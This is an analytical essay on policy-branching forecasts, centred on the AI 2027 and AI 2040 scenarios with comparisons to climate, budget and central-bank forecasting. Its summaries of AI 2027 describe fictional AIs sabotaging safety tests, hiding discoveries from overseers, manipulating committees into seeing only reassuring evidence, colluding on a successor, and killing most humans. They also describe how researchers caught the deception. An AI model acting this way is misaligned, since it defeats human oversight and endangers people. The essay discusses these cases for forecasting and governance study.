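# Should forecasts branch on policy choices, and do scenarios shape policy?

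## What is a forecast that branches on policy choices?

A forecast branches on policy when it describes several futures that divide at a decision by a government, a company or another body. The practice is older than the current debate about AI. Climate researchers calculate how much the world would warm under strict and lax emissions policies, planners at the oil company Shell write contrasting scenarios for its managers, and military staffs simulate crises to see where different orders lead. Forecasters can instead predict the decision too and describe a single future.

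*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a recent example of a forecast that branches on a policy choice. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 onward as it builds AI systems that take over more and more of its own research. By September 2027 its best model, Agent-4, outperforms any human researcher, and the safety staff suspect that it is working against them. Agent-4 does better on some safety tests when random noise is added to it, which suggests that it had been sabotaging them. Probes of its internal workings also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. This evidence is not proof, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A joint committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model.

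The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes that make the warning signs go away, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying, shuts it down and builds more transparent models. This ending leaves the committee in control of a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task), which it uses largely well. The endings diverge because two committee members change their votes. Members have a reason not to switch to slowing down, because they would stand to lose a lot of power, as the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, points out in its summary.

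### The terms

A *forecast* is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that later events can confirm or refute. A *scenario* is a detailed, internally consistent description of one possible future, with or without a probability. Scholars have disagreed for decades about how to define "scenario". *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) combines parts of existing definitions: a scenario is set in the future, concerns external forces, is possible and plausible, and takes the form of a story.

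Sources disagree on whether a scenario can also be a forecast. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, states in its *Glossary* that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered their scenario, *AI 2027*, as a best guess and named predictive accuracy as their goal. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) also uses the term broadly. It sorts studies of the future by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. It counts studies of what will happen as scenarios because many practitioners did, though it admits that pioneers of the method would have objected. The broader usage seems better for AI, because "scenario" describes the form of a text and "forecast" describes what its author claims. One text can therefore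 be both, as *AI 2027* is.

A *conditional forecast* states what follows if some condition holds. Climate researchers call something close to this a projection, as distinct from a prediction. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* defines a climate prediction as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually develop, usually with probabilities. A climate projection is the simulated response of the climate to a scenario of future emissions. If emissions turn out differently, that doesn't make the projection wrong, because it only describes what would happen under that scenario.

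When the condition is a decision, each option opens a *policy branch*, the future that follows from that option. The *branch point* is the moment at which the futures divide. Most decisions in a scenario are not branch points. In *AI 2027*, for example, China's leader commits in mid-2026 to nationalising his country's AI research. That is as much a policy choice as the committee's vote, and arguably a bigger one, but *AI 2027* gives a single prediction for it, as it does for the number of chips.

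Comparing branches requires a *baseline*, the future against which one measures a policy. In the IPCC's usage, a baseline may assume no climate policy, or only the policies already in place or planned. Suppose a country passed a coal tax last year. The tax cuts emissions relative to a no-policy baseline, but not relative to a current-policy baseline, which already includes it. The IPCC (2014) described baselines as counterfactual constructions that show how high emissions would go without further effort, not as predictions.

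Finally, a *normative scenario* describes what its authors think should happen and how it could come about. One example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project wrote that it would have arrived in 2030 without their intervention, so the scenario includes a baseline. The authors recommend the agreement, which they call Plan A, but do not expect it. They do offer the consequences they depict as predictions, so the scenario contains a conditional forecast, and a reader who thinks the agreement hopelessly unlikely can still dispute what would follow from it. *AI 2040* also compares Plan A with four other American responses, each in effect a policy branch.

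The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is harder to classify. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it by asking what would most likely leave humans in control, so it isn't quite a best guess about what would follow a vote to slow down. It isn't a plan either, because they thought slowing down was better than racing but did not endorse many of the choices that come afterwards. In the terms of Börjeson and colleagues, the race ending addresses what will happen, while the slowdown ending is closer to addressing how to reach a target. Readers who treat both endings as best guesses will overestimate what the vote alone achieves.

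### What a future can divide on

A forecast can branch on a choice someone controls, an outside event, or a fact nobody yet knows. *AI 2027* has an example of each within a few weeks of story time.

The choice is the committee's vote. The outside event comes shortly before it, when a whistleblower leaks the safety staff's memo to the *New York Times*. The committee doesn't control the leak, but the public anger that follows is one of the two reasons *AI 2027* gives for the vote to slow down. *AI 2027* could have branched there, with one future in which the memo leaks and another in which it doesn't. The unknown fact is whether Agent-4 is plotting against its makers. The evidence is circumstantial on the day of the vote, and the vote can't change whether the plot is real.

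Agent-4 is hostile in both endings of *AI 2027*. But the committee can press on or slow down, and Agent-4 could be hostile or harmless, so there are four possible futures, and *AI 2027* shows only two. In one of the missing futures, the committee presses on with a harmless Agent-4 and wins the race. In the other, it slows down unnecessarily and gives up its lead. A committee member who has read only the two published endings has seen the case for caution at its strongest. The team behind the scenario wasn't trying to mislead readers, since it explored many other branches and invited readers to write their own, but the example shows how much a forecaster decides by choosing where the story branches.

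Some scenario writers deliberately branch their futures on unknown facts. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and how concentrated control of it is. In the one where progress stalls, a leading company bets on a last enormous training run, using five times more computing power than any public model has had. In one ending, the run brings modest gains, investors pull out, and AI becomes a useful everyday tool. In the other, the run works, a competitor releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and hackers get a version without its safeguards. A government can learn from these endings what to prepare for, but not whether the company should have made the bet, because the company makes the same bet in both.

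Forecasts can also vary the circumstances. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reworked *AI 2027* and, among other changes, put two strong rivals only a month behind OpenBrain.

The three kinds of branch point are easy to tell apart on paper, but they mix in practice. The slowdown ending turns out well because the committee votes to slow down and the researchers then find a training method that gives their AI the right goals. The committee controlled its vote, but not whether such a method could be found in the few months available. If the researchers had found nothing that worked, the same vote could have led to an outcome close to that of the race ending.

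Whether something counts as a choice or an outside event also depends on who is considering it. The vote is a choice for ten people and an outside event for everyone else, including the Chinese rival and nearly all of the scenario's readers. Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) notes that whether society decarbonises is not within the company's control, and that only governments can create the framework for it. For Shell's managers, government policy is an outside event to prepare for. An official who can set that policy may instead want to know which of the same futures to choose.

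### Plausible and probable

A future is *plausible* when someone judges it possible enough to study, without stating a probability. Two plausible futures may therefore have very different chances, such as 40% and 2%. Shell deliberately sets a low threshold because it wants managers to consider even events that may be only remotely possible. Two of its three current scenarios explore what could happen on plausible assumptions. The third, a normative scenario called Horizon, assumes that society tries to hold warming to 1.5°C. Shell claims that the scenario's energy assumptions are technically possible, but doesn't claim that they are plausible.

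A probability commits its author to more, and readers can misread it in more ways. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as a human at all kinds of tasks. Their median dates, by which they thought it was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. These estimates are consistent, because if 2027 has a 15% chance and every other year has less, then 2027 is the most likely year but still has an 85% chance of being wrong. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website to prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

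With policy branches there are two different probabilities to keep track of: the chance that decision-makers take a given branch, and the chance of some outcome once they have. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gave numbers of the latter sort. He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the most ambitious of his plans, Plan A, and at 75% under Plan E, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort to prevent one. To get from there to an overall forecast one has to weight each branch by its chance of happening. If these two plans were the only possibilities, the sum would be:

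overall risk = (chance of Plan A × 7%) + (chance of Plan E × 75%)

Someone who gives Plan A a one in ten chance of being adopted gets an overall risk of about 68%, while someone who thinks the two plans equally likely gets 41%. They agree about what each policy would do, and their forecasts differ by 27 points only because they disagree about how likely each plan is to be adopted. Publishing only the overall figure hides this, and publishing only the branches leaves out how likely the good one is. Forecasters do sometimes estimate that probability. In an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, discussed why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the Plan A of *AI 2040*.

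### Four traditions, two questions

AI scenarios describe the arrival of very capable AI as a dated story in which companies and governments decide how fast to go. Shell's planners write small sets of contrasting futures and present them to the company's leaders. For the climate pathways that the IPCC uses, modellers combine assumptions about population, economy and policy, and compute the resulting emissions and warming. In nuclear war games, people play the leaders in a conflict, and their choices determine what happens next.

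| Tradition | Who makes the choice at the branch? | Are there probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| AI scenarios | A company, a government or both, with the authors writing out the options | Sometimes, for dates and for risks under a plan; less often for the choice itself |
| Shell's scenarios | Governments and society at large, outside Shell's control | No |
| Climate pathways | Governments, through policies that the modellers assume | Not for the pathways themselves |
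| Nuclear war games | The players, during the game | Seldom |

War games record what real people do when they play the members of a committee, whereas a written scenario relies on its writers' idea of what the committee would do. The players have nothing real at stake, however. AI forecasters have borrowed from this approach. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, discussion-based games in which participants take roles and respond to an unfolding crisis.

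The question of whether forecasts should branch on policy at all arises in all four traditions. A forecaster who also predicts the policy gives an answer that readers can check against events, but may tell policymakers little about how outcomes depend on their choices. A forecaster who branches gives policymakers that information, but can avoid ever predicting what they will choose.

Another question is whether the resulting stories improve decisions, worsen them or leave them unchanged. Powerful people do read them. Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*, and Shell reports that its leadership teams have used scenarios to help make decisions for more than 50 years. Neither fact shows that anybody made better decisions. A pair of vivid endings might show a committee what depends on its vote, or it might convince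 the members that they have only two options and that events will happen on the story's date. So branching could be the right way to present a forecaster's beliefs and still lead readers to make worse decisions.

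## Why condition a forecast on a policy choice?

The case for branching starts with arithmetic. Weighting each branch by its chance of happening, as with Greenblatt's Plans A and E, gives a single overall forecast, but nobody can recover the separate figures from it. The general rule is the law of total probability:

P(outcome) = P(policy 1) × P(outcome | policy 1) + P(policy 2) × P(outcome | policy 2) + …

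Here P means "the probability of" and the vertical bar means "given". The sum has to include every policy that decision-makers might adopt, and the policies mustn't overlap.

### Who needs which number

Take an invented case in which a government will either slow down AI development or race ahead. It slows down with probability 0.2, and a catastrophe then has probability 0.10. It races with probability 0.8, and a catastrophe then has probability 0.40. The overall probability of a catastrophe is:

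0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.34

A minister who is about to vote on the matter needs to know that racing adds 30 percentage points to the risk. She can't get that from the figure of 34%. She can't even work out which option is safer, because very different pairs of numbers produce the same total:

| Risk after slowing down | Risk after racing | Overall risk | Effect of slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
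| 10% | 40% | 34% | Cuts the risk by 30 points |
| 34% | 34% | 34% | None |
| 50% | 30% | 34% | Adds 20 points |

The overall figure also includes a guess about how the vote will go, which is the very thing she is deciding. She may be curious about how her colleagues lean, but that has no bearing on which option is safer. (All this assumes that the 10% and the 40% reflect what the decision would cause, and not just what tends to accompany it.)

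A bystander may also need to know the overall risk. Suppose an official in a neighbouring country, which has no say in the decision, is considering an emergency stockpile that costs $1 billion and would save $4 billion in a catastrophe. At an overall risk of 34%, the expected saving is $1.36 billion, so she should buy it. With only the branches, she couldn't tell whether to buy it, because the expected saving is $0.4 billion if the government slows down and $1.6 billion if it races. If she can wait for the vote, she can use the branches and buy the stockpile only if the government races.

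Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that national security leaders rarely get to choose what to care about. The September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Biden administration's hope of stable relations with Moscow. On this view, even presidents cannot control most events, so they need overall forecasts for those and conditional forecasts for the few they can decide.

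### Forecasts that change what they predict

The overall figure has another weakness, which is that publishing it can make it wrong. A *self-affecting forecast* is one whose publication changes the chance that it comes true. Suppose the government's leaders read that the risk is 34%, take fright, and become more willing to slow down, so that the probability of a slowdown rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The overall risk is now:

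0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.22

The published forecast is 12 points too high because people believed it. The leaders will probably choose differently now, but the consequences of each choice are the same, so the two conditional figures are as good as before. This is a strong argument for publishing the branches, although the 10% and the 40% would change too if the alarm also made a slowdown more thorough or prompted a rival to speed up.

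A forecast that an epidemic will spread, for example, can lead to drastic public health measures. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that the forecast may then look inaccurate in hindsight, largely because people acted on it.

Publication can also push events towards the forecast. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton told the story of a flourishing bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and ruin it by withdrawing their savings. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He thought this happened only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't alter its orbit. He also noted that such an error is hard to correct, because the prophet can cite the outcome as proof of having been right from the start.

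Another of Merton's examples is closer to the case of the invented government. Two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the growing stockpiles help cause the war. A forecast that gives racing a probability of 0.8 might convince the leaders that their rival will never slow down. If the chance of a slowdown fell to 0.1 as a result, the overall risk would rise to 37%. In a footnote, Merton called the opposite case, in which a prediction changes people's behaviour so much that it fails, a "suicidal prophecy".

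A forecaster might try to allow for the audience's reaction before publishing a figure. Juan Carlos Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the question of whether such a figure can be right back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them wrong. But in 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the social scientist Herbert Simon, in a separate paper, proved that under certain conditions there is a forecast that influences events and still comes true.

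Both proofs rely on a *fixed point*, a figure that stays accurate after it is published. Suppose the forecaster notices that the risk has fallen to 22% and publishes that instead. The leaders relax, the chance of a slowdown drops back to 0.2, and the risk returns to 34%. Publishing 34% lowers the risk to 22% again, and the cycle can repeat forever. But if the leaders' willingness to slow down rises steadily with the published risk, publishing 28%, halfway between the two, works. The probability of a slowdown is then 0.4, and the risk is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.28.

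The general argument is easiest to see on a graph with the published probability on the horizontal axis and the real probability that results from it on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 100%. A forecast is accurate wherever the curve meets the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal. The curve can't start below the diagonal or end above it, so if it is unbroken, it has to meet the diagonal somewhere.

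"Unbroken" means that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the real probability. Suppose instead that the leaders will slow down if the published risk is above 30% and race otherwise. Any figure above 30% then leads to a real risk of 10%, and any figure of 30% or less leads to a real risk of 40%, so no published figure is correct.

Economists have disagreed about how often a correct forecast exists. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that at least one exists in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of markets under uncertainty and found that, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct one may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy. Even where a correct forecast exists, finding it takes some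 knowledge of how the audience will react.

Machine learning researchers now study the same problem as *performative prediction*. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because it predicts that the applicant is likely to default. The high rate then makes default more likely. When a model no longer fits the data, the usual response is to retrain it on newer data, but the retrained model changes people's behaviour again. The paper calls a model *performatively stable* if it is a fixed point of this process, meaning that it is the best model for the data that result from using it, so retraining would leave it unchanged.

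They proved that repeated retraining reaches such a point quickly if a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data and the measure of error meets some technical conditions. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. The forecaster who alternates between 34% and 22% narrowly fails to meet them, because each 12-point change in the published figure moves the real risk 12 points the other way. If the leaders reacted a little less strongly, the forecasts would gradually approach the fixed point.

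When a forecast affects the outcome, the forecast that comes true can have a larger average error than another forecast. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, to use illustrative numbers, that the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and that each additional percentage point in the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75% then exactly matches the real chance of heads. A forecast of about 83% has a slightly smaller average squared error, even though the chance of heads is then only about 77%, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

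The proofs of 1954 showed that accurate forecasts exist but not how to find them. Perdomo's 2025 paper showed that a forecaster can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average, and do so efficiently, even when people's reactions jump suddenly. The forecaster does this by choosing among forecasts at random. If many governments slow down only when the published risk is above 30%, for example, a forecaster could announce 31% to a third of them and 30% to the rest. The first group would slow down and face a risk of 10%, while the others would race and face 40%. About 30% of all the governments would suffer a catastrophe, close to what was announced, though each government would have received the wrong figure for its own risk.

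Perdomo warns that such forecasts can be accurate but of little value. A forecast of 50% for everybody may be perfectly accurate only because it leaves everybody with a 50% chance, when a different forecast would have led to far more predictable outcomes. His method also relies on many rounds of forecasts and results. A bank can get these from thousands of loans, but a government may decide only once whether to build superintelligence.

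When a forecast affects its own outcome, a forecaster who wants to prevent a catastrophe also has a reason to exaggerate. In the invented case, 28% is the only overall figure that would be accurate once published, but publishing 34% would lower the real risk to 22%. Readers who know about this incentive have a reason to discount the forecast. Publishing the 10% and the 40% largely avoids the problem, because the forecaster can get those figures right without guessing how readers will respond.

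### Budget offices and central banks

Conditional forecasts are routine in government. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which provides budget analysis to the US Congress, projects the budget and the economy over ten years, assuming that current laws on taxes and spending will generally stay in place. In *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*, CBO explains that these baseline projections are meant as a benchmark for proposed legislation, not as predictions. A baseline that included a tax cut CBO expected Congress to pass would be a poor benchmark, because the tax cut would seem to cost nothing when somebody proposed it.

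However, a baseline that assumes current law can be far from what happens. In March 2026, CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, told a Senate subcommittee that CBO's projected deficits for 2026–2035 were $1.4 trillion larger in total than in its January 2025 projections (*The Budget and Economic Outlook*, 2026). The increase was only 6%, but it included much larger changes that partly offset each other. A 2025 tax and spending law added $4.7 trillion and the administration's actions on immigration added $0.5 trillion, while higher tariffs subtracted $3.0 trillion. Anyone who had read the January 2025 baseline as a prediction would have been much further off if these policies had not happened to offset each other. An investor deciding whether to lend to the United States for ten years does not control its policies, and so needs a forecast that includes the laws Congress will probably pass.

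Even CBO's "current law" baseline is partly a forecast of what Congress will do. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), in *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline*, lists several places where the baseline departs from current law. CBO assumes that certain expiring programmes will continue, that the spending Congress sets each year will grow with inflation unless a legal cap limits it, and that the government will keep spending even if it reaches the legal limit on its debt. CRFB considers these departures sensible, since a baseline in which Congress never funded the government again would help nobody.

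Forecasting is harder for central banks, because their forecasts depend on their own decisions. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets the interest rate to keep inflation at 2%, and it also publishes a forecast of inflation. That forecast has usually assumed that the interest rate will follow the path implied by financial markets, so readers have to infer what the committee plans to do. If inflation ends up below 2% on the market path, the committee probably intends to set lower rates than the markets imply. In *Central reservations*, committee member Alan Taylor (2026) described this as "a convoluted fixed-point problem", in which the audience had to go back and forth between the market path and the path the committee would need.

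After large forecasting errors during the inflation of the early 2020s, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) found that other central banks had done about as badly, and that the shocks of those years had probably made unusually large errors inevitable. But Bernanke objected to the prominence of the central forecast. It was based on the interest-rate path that markets expected, which might not match the committee's own views, and it didn't by itself explain why the committee had chosen a particular rate. He recommended giving it less emphasis and adding alternative scenarios, including policy branches that compare the effects of different interest-rate paths.

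Bernanke didn't recommend that the Bank publish the interest rate path it expects to choose, as reported in City AM's *Bank of England commits to 'once in a generation' reform*. People who follow the Bank closely discussed that omission at length, according to Aikman and Barwell (2026), who collected reactions to the review. Sweden's Riksbank and the Federal Reserve come closer to predicting their own decisions. The Riksbank publishes a path for its interest rate, and the Federal Reserve publishes the path each of its policymakers prefers.

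In April 2026, after a conflict in the Middle East had driven up energy prices, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gave three scenarios instead of a central forecast. Inflation peaked a little above 3.5% in Scenarios A and B and above 6% in Scenario C. The scenarios differed in energy prices and in how strongly wages and other prices responded, so they branched on matters outside the committee's control. All three assumed the same market path for interest rates. Staff then used simple rules to simulate how the Bank might respond in each scenario. Under these rules, rates in Scenario C would have to go well above the market path.

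The central forecast had returned by July, when the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* presented it as a reasonable baseline alongside a milder scenario and an adverse one, with illustrative policy paths for all three. In November the committee raised its rate from 3.75% to 4%. The Bank expected inflation to reach about 5% by mid-2027 and stressed that policy was "not on a pre-set path".

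Taylor welcomed the scenarios but argued that they can't replace a central forecast. A scenario is optimistic or pessimistic only relative to a central forecast, so the Bank has one even when it doesn't publish it. Households and firms also need some idea of the most likely path, and if the Bank doesn't provide one, markets and commentators will. This seems right, and it applies beyond central banking. Forecasters who publish branches have good reason to say less about the overall forecast, but they should still have one.

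The Bank's experience also shows where conditional forecasts get difficult. In *Ignore the rate rise, worry about the forecast*, Simon Pittaway (2026) described how traders raised their expectations for interest rates as soon as the conflict began. Rates on new mortgages rose by about a percentage point, costing a typical first-time buyer an extra £140 a month, even though the Bank had not changed its own rate. People had reacted to a policy they thought likely, so the effects of holding rates steady depended on whether anybody had expected the Bank to do so. A forecaster can't always separate the effects of a decision from the effects of what people expected it to be.

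### Objections to branching

Ten decisions with two options each make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, which is too many to write or read. But a forecaster can branch on one decision and average over the other nine, using the law of total probability within each branch. That leaves two branches, each summarising 512 paths. Averaging over a decision does little harm if its options lead to similar outcomes. If the risk differs by one percentage point between two options, the average is within a point of both. Branching on a decision is worthwhile when its options lead to very different outcomes and the reader has some influence over which one is chosen.

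Cutting the number of branches loses information. The Bank's three scenarios of April 2026 came from a grid of nine, which combined three paths for energy prices with three strengths of the response in wages and prices. The published scenarios changed both at once, and Taylor complained that this made it difficult to tell how much each contributed. He plotted all nine in his speech. The size of the energy shock drove most of the differences between the paths in the first year. The response in wages and prices added little until the second and third years, so the omission mattered more to readers looking further ahead.

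The author also chooses which options to include and may leave out the best one. Suppose the invented government could also reach a verified agreement with its rival, which would cut the risk to 5%. A minister who has seen only the figures of 10% and 40% will vote to slow down, believing she has picked the safest course. A single forecast can overlook the agreement too, but it doesn't look like a complete list of choices. The omission also distorts the overall figure, because the author has given the agreement's share of the probability to the other two options.

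The best remedy is to let the decision-makers choose the options. CBO analyzes bills that members of Congress propose, and Bernanke recommended that the committee and the Bank's staff choose the scenarios together early in each forecasting round. People who write AI scenarios for the general public have no decision-maker to do this with. They can add a branch for "something else" and, as *AI 2027* did, invite readers to propose alternatives, but the options they describe in detail will probably still dominate the discussion.

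Branches may also suggest a freedom to choose that the actors lack. A 0.2 probability of a slowdown could mean that the government is free to slow down but probably won't want to, or that it would like to but a rival's progress or domestic politics will prevent it in four cases out of five. In the second case, the minister can't secure the 10% risk just by voting for a slowdown. Chorev and Predd's examples of presidents whose plans collapsed suggest that such obstacles are common, and they are especially likely when several governments have to act together.

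An author can deal with much of this by stating what would have to be true for each option to be available, and by placing the branch point early enough that the options are still open. Leaving out an unlikely branch can also do harm. In Merton's example, two nations armed because they believed they had no alternative to war. Chorev and Predd argue that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind recent crises but failed to plan for the hardest cases, which is a reason to examine several futures while there is still time to prepare, rather than wait for events.

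Finally, two branches shown side by side look equally likely. A reader who weights 10% and 40% equally gets an overall risk of 25%, nine points below the forecaster's 34%. The Bank's scenarios had the same problem. Taylor considered Scenarios A and B reasonably central, whereas Scenario C assumed energy prices that staff placed at roughly the 95th percentile. He also passed on a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former member of the committee, that people who see an odd number of scenarios tend to assume the middle one is the central case. In April that would have been Scenario B, but the forecast the Bank would traditionally have published lay between A and B.

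Taylor suggested publishing some guidance on probabilities along with the scenarios. This is more awkward for policy branches, since some researchers object to giving probabilities to human choices at all, and publishing the probability of a slowdown can affect whether it happens. But the published probability does much less harm when the conditional figures appear next to it. A reader who thinks the leaders have changed their minds can replace 0.2 with 0.6 and work out the new overall risk of 22% without waiting for an update.

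## How do AI 2027 and AI 2040 branch on governance decisions?

*AI 2027* doesn't state how likely each vote is, but the order in which the endings were written gives a hint. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, as the most plausible continuation they could think of, and added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful one. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project instead wrote a long, detailed story about the branch it wants but doesn't expect, and short summaries of the alternatives.

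### How the story reaches the vote

In the shared part of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses each model to speed up the research that produces the next one. In early 2026, Agent-1 makes the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and by September Agent-4 raises it to about 50 times the original, or roughly a year of progress every week. The human staff can't check work at that speed, so they leave most of the checking to Agent-3, which is less capable than Agent-4.

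*AI 2027* could have branched earlier, on any of several large government decisions. In February 2027, the President receives a memo whose options go as far as full nationalisation of OpenBrain, and he puts off any major action. In July, the company's American rivals push for immediate regulation and fail. In August, China sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success. By October, when the committee can pause, China is two months behind, and the only ways to protect the American lead are an attack on the Chinese project or a last-minute treaty, both of which seem extreme. A branch in August would have tested the treaty more fairly.

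The vote also depends on OpenBrain catching Agent-4 scheming. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in a footnote that it is very plausible such scheming would go unnoticed. There would then be no memo, no leak and probably no vote, so the two endings cover only futures in which someone discovers the scheming.

In the committee's meetings, the worried researchers ask for a stop to all internal use of Agent-4, and less worried colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive. The CEO, who only pretends to be neutral, proposes a compromise with more safety training, better monitoring and almost no loss of speed. This is believable because the option that leads to the "race" ending looks moderate, so members can choose it without thinking of themselves as reckless.

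### What follows each vote

If the committee continues, Agent-4 spends the autumn designing Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By November 2027, Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans, and it makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence. China is now three months behind, and its safety researchers have frightened its leader, so he offers large concessions in return for a pause. The President refuses because America is winning. In 2028, the American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own side's military to build new weapons against the other. A peace treaty ends the arms race in 2029, and both countries replace their AIs with Consensus-1, a successor the AIs designed together. It serves only those AIs, and it kills almost everyone once people get in the way of its factories.

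If the committee slows down, OpenBrain first locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to write to each other in English. Researchers then question isolated copies from earlier weeks about the same work. Because the copies can't coordinate their lies, they contradict each other, which reveals that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries it meant to use on its successor. OpenBrain shuts it down and trains Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December the company has lost its lead. The President compensates by closing the advanced AI projects of five American rivals and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain. In January 2028, researchers produce Safer-2, which has the goals they intended and helps them build its successors.

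The vote in AI 2027 hardly changes when superintelligence arrives, but it does change whether humans find out what is wrong with their AI while they can still fix it. In the slowdown ending, Safer-3 gives the President three options in February 2028: do nothing, race hard or make a deal with China. He chooses to race. When Safer-4 reaches superintelligence in April, some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain carries on because China is close behind. The race ending doesn't reach superintelligence much sooner, if at all, since it describes Agent-5 as far beyond human geniuses in every field by mid-2028.

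The treaty appears in this ending too. Safer-4 and its Chinese counterpart agree on their own Consensus-1 in July 2028, but this time the American AI is loyal to its makers while the Chinese one secretly betrays its government. The Chinese government falls in 2030, and other countries join a world government under obvious American control. Readers in China, or even in France, might not consider this the hopeful ending.

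### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and repeatedly asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. Besides running tabletop exercises, they got feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the result in a livelier style. The team states on its website that the scenario is not a recommendation.

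AI 2027 becomes much more speculative as it goes on. It bases the story up to the end of 2026 largely on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, when AI begins to speed up AI research, it says progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. By the time of the vote, the forecast depends on guessing the strategy of systems more capable than its authors, which AI 2027 compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The story therefore branches where the forecast is weakest, and the endings deserve much less confidence than the chapters before them. This is hard to avoid, because the decisions that matter most are likely to come late.

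*Thoughts on AI 2027* points out that a writer who builds a scenario one step at a time, always picking the most plausible next step, ends up with a story in which nothing unexpected happens. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published this reply, but its author wasn't speaking for the whole institute. In reality, there may be a war over Taiwan, a tariff on chips or a criminal CEO. Such surprises can slow AI down more than they can speed it up, so a scenario without them will tend to show AI advancing too fast. Adding a few particular surprises wouldn't quite solve this, because each one would be unlikely.

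### Does the branch isolate the decision?

A clean test of a policy would change one decision and let everything else follow from it. The endings of *AI 2027* start from the same premises, but they differ in much more than the vote:

| What differs | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Does the vote explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety expertise | About ten specialists with access to the project | Several dozen outsiders join, then hundreds | Mostly |
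| Computing power | No merger of American companies | OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20% to 50% | No, this takes a separate decision |
| Giving AI the intended goals | Quick fixes fail | Researchers find a method that works by January 2028 | Partly, since more people are looking for one |
| Human power struggles | The AIs gain control of both governments | Nobody on the committee seizes power, and the 2028 election is mostly fair | No |
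| China | Asks for a pause, and the President refuses | Considers war but doesn't start one | Partly |

The merger of computing power is the clearest example of how the endings differ in more than the vote. The White House plans the merger in August 2027, before the paths divide, but the government carries it out only in the slowdown ending. The merger also depends on the rival companies' leaders accepting token payments and not suing. Without it, OpenBrain would have entered 2028 level with China and with no obvious way to pull ahead. Isolating the effect of the vote would require a scenario with a slowdown but no merger, and perhaps one with a race and a merger.

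In AI 2027's slowdown ending, technical luck matters at least as much as the governance decision. The researchers find the right training method within about three months, and nothing goes wrong when they use Agent-4, which they already distrust, to help build Safer-1.

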